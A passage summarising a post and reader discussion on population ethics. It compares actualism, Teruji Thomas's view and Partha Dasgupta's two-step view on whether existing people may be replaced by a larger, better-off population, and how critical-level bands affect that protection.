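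One form of actualism permits an option if no other option would be better for the people who exist once the agent takes it. It permits leaving the original hundred alone, because then only they exist and this option is best for them. But it also permits replacement, because the people who then exist include the 1,000 newcomers, whose gains outweigh the hundred's loss. On Teruji Thomas's view, one option beats another only if it involves less harm and more total welfare. Leaving the hundred alone involves less harm and replacing them yields more welfare, so neither option beats the other, which reproduces the gap. According to the post, Thomas's view always permits an option with the highest possible total welfare, so it can't forbid a replacement that maximizes total welfare. In the larger case, both views recommend the replacement future.

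The view that the post's author tentatively prefers comes from the economist Partha Dasgupta. It works in two steps:

1. rule out any outcome that is worse than another available outcome with the same number of people; and
2. from what remains, choose what is best for the people who will exist whatever happens.

The servant future drops out because the replacement future contains the same number of people and is better. The human future then wins, because it is better for the 8 billion. (A wider version, which also compares average welfare among possible people, chooses replacement.)

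The post suggests replacing step 1 with agreement among several complete rankings, such as a range of critical levels. This suits an agent with a critical band. The agent would use the welfare of existing people, rather than chance or cost, to decide between the options that the band leaves open. With levels from 0 to 70, both plans for the hundred pass step 1, and step 2 requires the agent to leave the hundred alone.

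Another reader objected that the order of the steps is arbitrary, since we could start by ruling out whatever is worst for existing people. In his example, a million people would live at welfare level 4 if nobody else existed, and at 200 if 99 million others also lived at 1. If there is a third option in which all 100 million live at 3, the view rules out the second, so the million have to settle for 4. The reply was that the view is indeed less person-affecting than presentism or necessitarianism, because it starts with what seems unambiguously better and only then considers existing people.

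That order also limits the protection. With critical levels from 0 to 40, replacing the hundred is better at every level, so step 1 rules out leaving them alone before the agent considers what is best for them. In the larger case, the replacement future is better than the human future at every critical level below about 10,900. The band would have to extend beyond that to protect the 8 billion, even though they and their descendants would have a welfare level of only 1,000. The band must extend higher as the lives an agent could create get better. If there is no limit to how good those lives could be, only a band with no upper limit would protect existing people in every case.
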